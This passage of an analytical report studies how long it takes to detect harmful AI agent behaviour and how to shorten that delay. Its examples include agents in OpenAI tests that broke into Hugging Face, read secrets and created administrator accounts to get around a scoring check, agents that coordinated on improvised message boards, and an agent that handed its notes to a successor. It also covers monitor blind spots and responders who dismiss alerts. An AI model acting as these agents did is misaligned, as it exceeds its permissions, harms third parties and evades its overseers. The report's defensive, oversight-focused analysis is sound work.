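Explanations of the attack changed during the investigation. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags. They believed that the test's scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get around this check. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. METR published this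 on August 26, 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure. METR still could not explain why many of the agents, including the main organisers, all stopped at about 01:30 on July 12.

Hugging Face answered a narrower question faster, using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Commercial models had first refused the work because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The intruders had compressed and encrypted their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after reproducing the encryption key.

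### How other cases compare

The published delays range from minutes to months, partly because they measure different things.

| Case | Delay | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three incidents found in July | Up to about three months | The company searched its stored test runs |
| Anthropic's January incident | About seven months | Staff came across the run while assembling transcripts for METR |
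| Claude's malicious package on PyPI | Less than one hour | PyPI removed the package |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 25–28 | At most about one month | The institute published an incident report |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | About 58 hours | Its security team cut off access |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | About nine days | Staff investigated a different attack |
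| Serious alerts from OpenAI's coding-agent monitor | Within 30 minutes | A person reviews the alert |

PyPI limited the damage by removing the package within an hour, but fifteen systems had already installed it. The removal did not reveal that Claude was responsible, which Anthropic learned only through its July review.

The figure for the UK AI Security Institute is an upper limit. The institute's tests ran from July 25 to 28, and its incident report was already public when METR linked to it on August 26, so the institute may have discovered the actions much earlier. METR mentions it as another case of agents improvising a message board, this time agents running on another company's models.

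OpenAI's 30-minute figure covers only the time after the monitor raises an alert. It excludes the time before the monitor reads a run and the time a reviewer needs to understand it. It also excludes harmful runs that the monitor misses, which could take months to discover.

These delays also understate the true average because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. Statisticians call the missing cases censored. If a company has found five incidents after an average of two months, and five others have been in its logs unnoticed for a year, the true average is at least seven months and still growing. A company that improves its search may report longer delays at first, because it starts to find old incidents. Anthropic found the incident with its longest delay because its staff looked at more runs.

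### Reading runs sooner

Reviewing activity more often is the simplest way to shorten the delay. If a monitor reads new records once every 24 hours, a harmful action goes unread for 12 hours on average. The agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several clusters. An attack that takes 13 hours and starts at a random time would end before the next daily reading 46% of the time. With hourly readings, the monitor would always read the first records of the attack at least 12 hours before it ended.

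Checking a long run more often takes more compute if the monitor has to reread the run each time to keep the context. People also receive flags before the agent's intent is clear, which makes some of those flags harder to judge.

*StepShield* evaluates monitors by their early intervention rate, the share of harmful runs they flag early enough for somebody to step in. A language model achieved 59% and a set of fixed rules 26%, a much larger gap than ordinary accuracy scores showed. Flagging the payments agent's command before it runs can save the customer records, while flagging the closing message can only help with the clean-up, yet both count equally toward recall.

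People still need to respond quickly to an early flag. On July 11, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, or about 160 every half hour. On July 19, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account.

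OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour, so this is weak evidence about how soon it would catch a new kind of attack. OpenAI's staff had also already received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and a later one would have helped only if it had led them to act.

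### Monitors that end a run

A blocking monitor, such as the one Anthropic built for its test environments, can end a run without waiting for a person. OpenAI has a similar system called auto-review, in which a second model checks commands that need special permission. OpenAI later tested it on runs from the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

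These tests don't measure how much legitimate work the monitor would have stopped. For example, OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks by customers would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe. OpenAI switches these safeguards off for such tests because it wants to measure what the models can do, and a monitor that ends every attempted attack would also end the test.

Ending a single run is also sometimes not enough. METR found that the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then organised hundreds of others. If a monitor had stopped only the original agent after that, the notes would still have been available. OpenAI is therefore building tools that can halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once.

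False alarms are much more disruptive if each one halts a whole experiment. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If an experiment has 20,000 harmless runs and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 86%. At one in 100,000, it is still 18%. A developer could limit the disruption by ending single runs on weak evidence and halting the whole experiment only when several runs show the same behaviour or an agent crosses a serious boundary.

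Late discovery also makes the response more disruptive. OpenAI shut down all runs of the internal model behind most of the attack, stopped its training and rebuilt parts of its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and as of August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold. Pausing one test in June would have disrupted far less work, though nobody could have known that at the time.

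### Flags that people dismiss

People traced the June 27 alert to its source and then let it pass, although it was correct. Anthropic's reviewers similarly dismissed some correct flags on faulty training environments.

A reviewer who expects a false alarm will usually be right. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate on Anthropic's July log, only 0.4% of flags were correct, so somebody who dismissed every one would be right 99.6% of the time. But the two possible mistakes have different costs. If p is the probability that a flag is correct, C the cost of an unnecessary pause and H the harm that a justified pause would prevent, pausing is worthwhile when

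p > C / (C + H)

If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent $10 million in damage from a harmful run, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 0.5%. A responder who is 95% sure that nothing is wrong should therefore still pause the run. These figures are invented, and real responders seldom know any of them precisely, but when the possible damage is large, believing that a run is probably harmless is a poor reason to let it continue.

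By default, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors should now notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody answers.

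This rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. On June 27, responders found an explanation within the company, and someone under time pressure could again accept "it is only ExploitGym" as proof that an alert is harmless. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. Such a list would have required responders to escalate the June alert even though they knew which test had caused it.

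The 30-minute limit can also encourage quick dismissals. Three experts with a large computing budget needed six days to understand part of the July attack, so responders will rarely understand a complicated case in half an hour. If most alerts are false and each pause delays colleagues, responders may learn to dismiss alerts with little thought, much as the testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer planted commands as their sessions went on. A company could check for this by planting synthetic attacks among its real alerts and measuring how often responders dismiss them and how long they take to decide.

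### When reporting deadlines start

Legal reporting deadlines start too late to limit most of these delays. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline that also depends on what the developer knows rather than when the agent acted.

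A reporting deadline can shift by weeks depending on when a developer is considered to know about an incident. New York's legislature passed a version of its bill in 2025 under which the 72 hours also began once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If that rule had applied to OpenAI and its agents' behaviour in June had counted as a reportable incident, the June 27 alert might have set a deadline of June 30, before the attack on Hugging Face. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI connected the two investigations on July 20, the deadline would have been July 23, ten days after the attack ended.

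California's law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar one in California.

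Neither deadline applies to harm that a developer has not discovered. Anthropic's January incident could remain in the company's records for seven months without triggering either one, and a developer that never searches its logs has little to report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it lets the developers decide how often to search for such incidents. Regulators could learn more by asking for the date of the agent's action as well as the date of discovery, because a company can meet a 72-hour deadline for an incident that happened seven months earlier.
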